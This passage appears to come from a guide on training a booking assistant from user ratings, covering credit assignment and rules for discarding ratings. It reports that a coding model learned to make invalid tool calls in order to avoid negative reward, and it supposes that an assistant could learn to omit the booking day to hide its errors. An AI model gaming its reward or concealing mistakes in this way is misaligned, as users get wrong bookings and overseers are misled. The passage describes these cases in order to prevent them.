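| Few or old ratings and nothing more specific | Use the ratings for monitoring | A sample read by people |

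Different conversations in the same dataset can fall into different rows. For example, a developer might trace the few complaints that name a fault to the turns responsible, and give every turn in the other conversations equal credit for the rating. Equal credit should also be the baseline for more complicated methods, since it needs no judge or simulator.

Passing the offline checks justifies a small training experiment, but not releasing the result. The experiment should track both ratings and the signs of the five errors. For the booking assistant, these signs include wrong bookings detected by a program, how often the assistant states the day in its confirmation, and how often it repairs an error after the user objects.

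### When to discard a rating

Some ratings fit no row of the table. A user may have rated the conversation before the result was visible, with nothing in the log to check the rating against. The cause may lie outside the conversation, as when every decent restaurant is full. Or the method may assign the blame to turn 2 on one run and turn 5 on the next. If the rating seems informed and the conversations are fresh and plentiful, giving every turn equal credit is a fair fallback. Otherwise, the developer should keep the rating for monitoring and leave it out of training rather than assign it to the last turn.

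However, discarding examples can create a new incentive. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The restaurant assistant could also learn to leave out the day if the trainer discards every rating from a user who never saw it. When the assistant has wrongly recorded Thursday, reading out the confirmation leads to an average rating of −1.25, while leaving out the day means the trainer discards the rating. Training then makes the assistant less likely to confirm the day when it has recorded the wrong one. The trainer should therefore count a missing confirmation as a fault and discard ratings only for reasons the assistant can't influence.

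Any rule for discarding ratings must also apply equally to good and bad ones. Suppose that 1,000 bookings include 200 with the wrong day, rated −1.25 on average, and 800 correct ones rated 0. If the trainer discards half of the bad ratings because the complaints are vague but keeps every good one, the average rises from −0.25 to −0.14. Relative to the average, each remaining wrong-day booking gets −1.11 instead of −1, but there are only 100 of them, so the total penalty for recording the wrong day falls by 44%. Good ratings rarely come with an explanation either, so a rule that requires one should remove most of them too.
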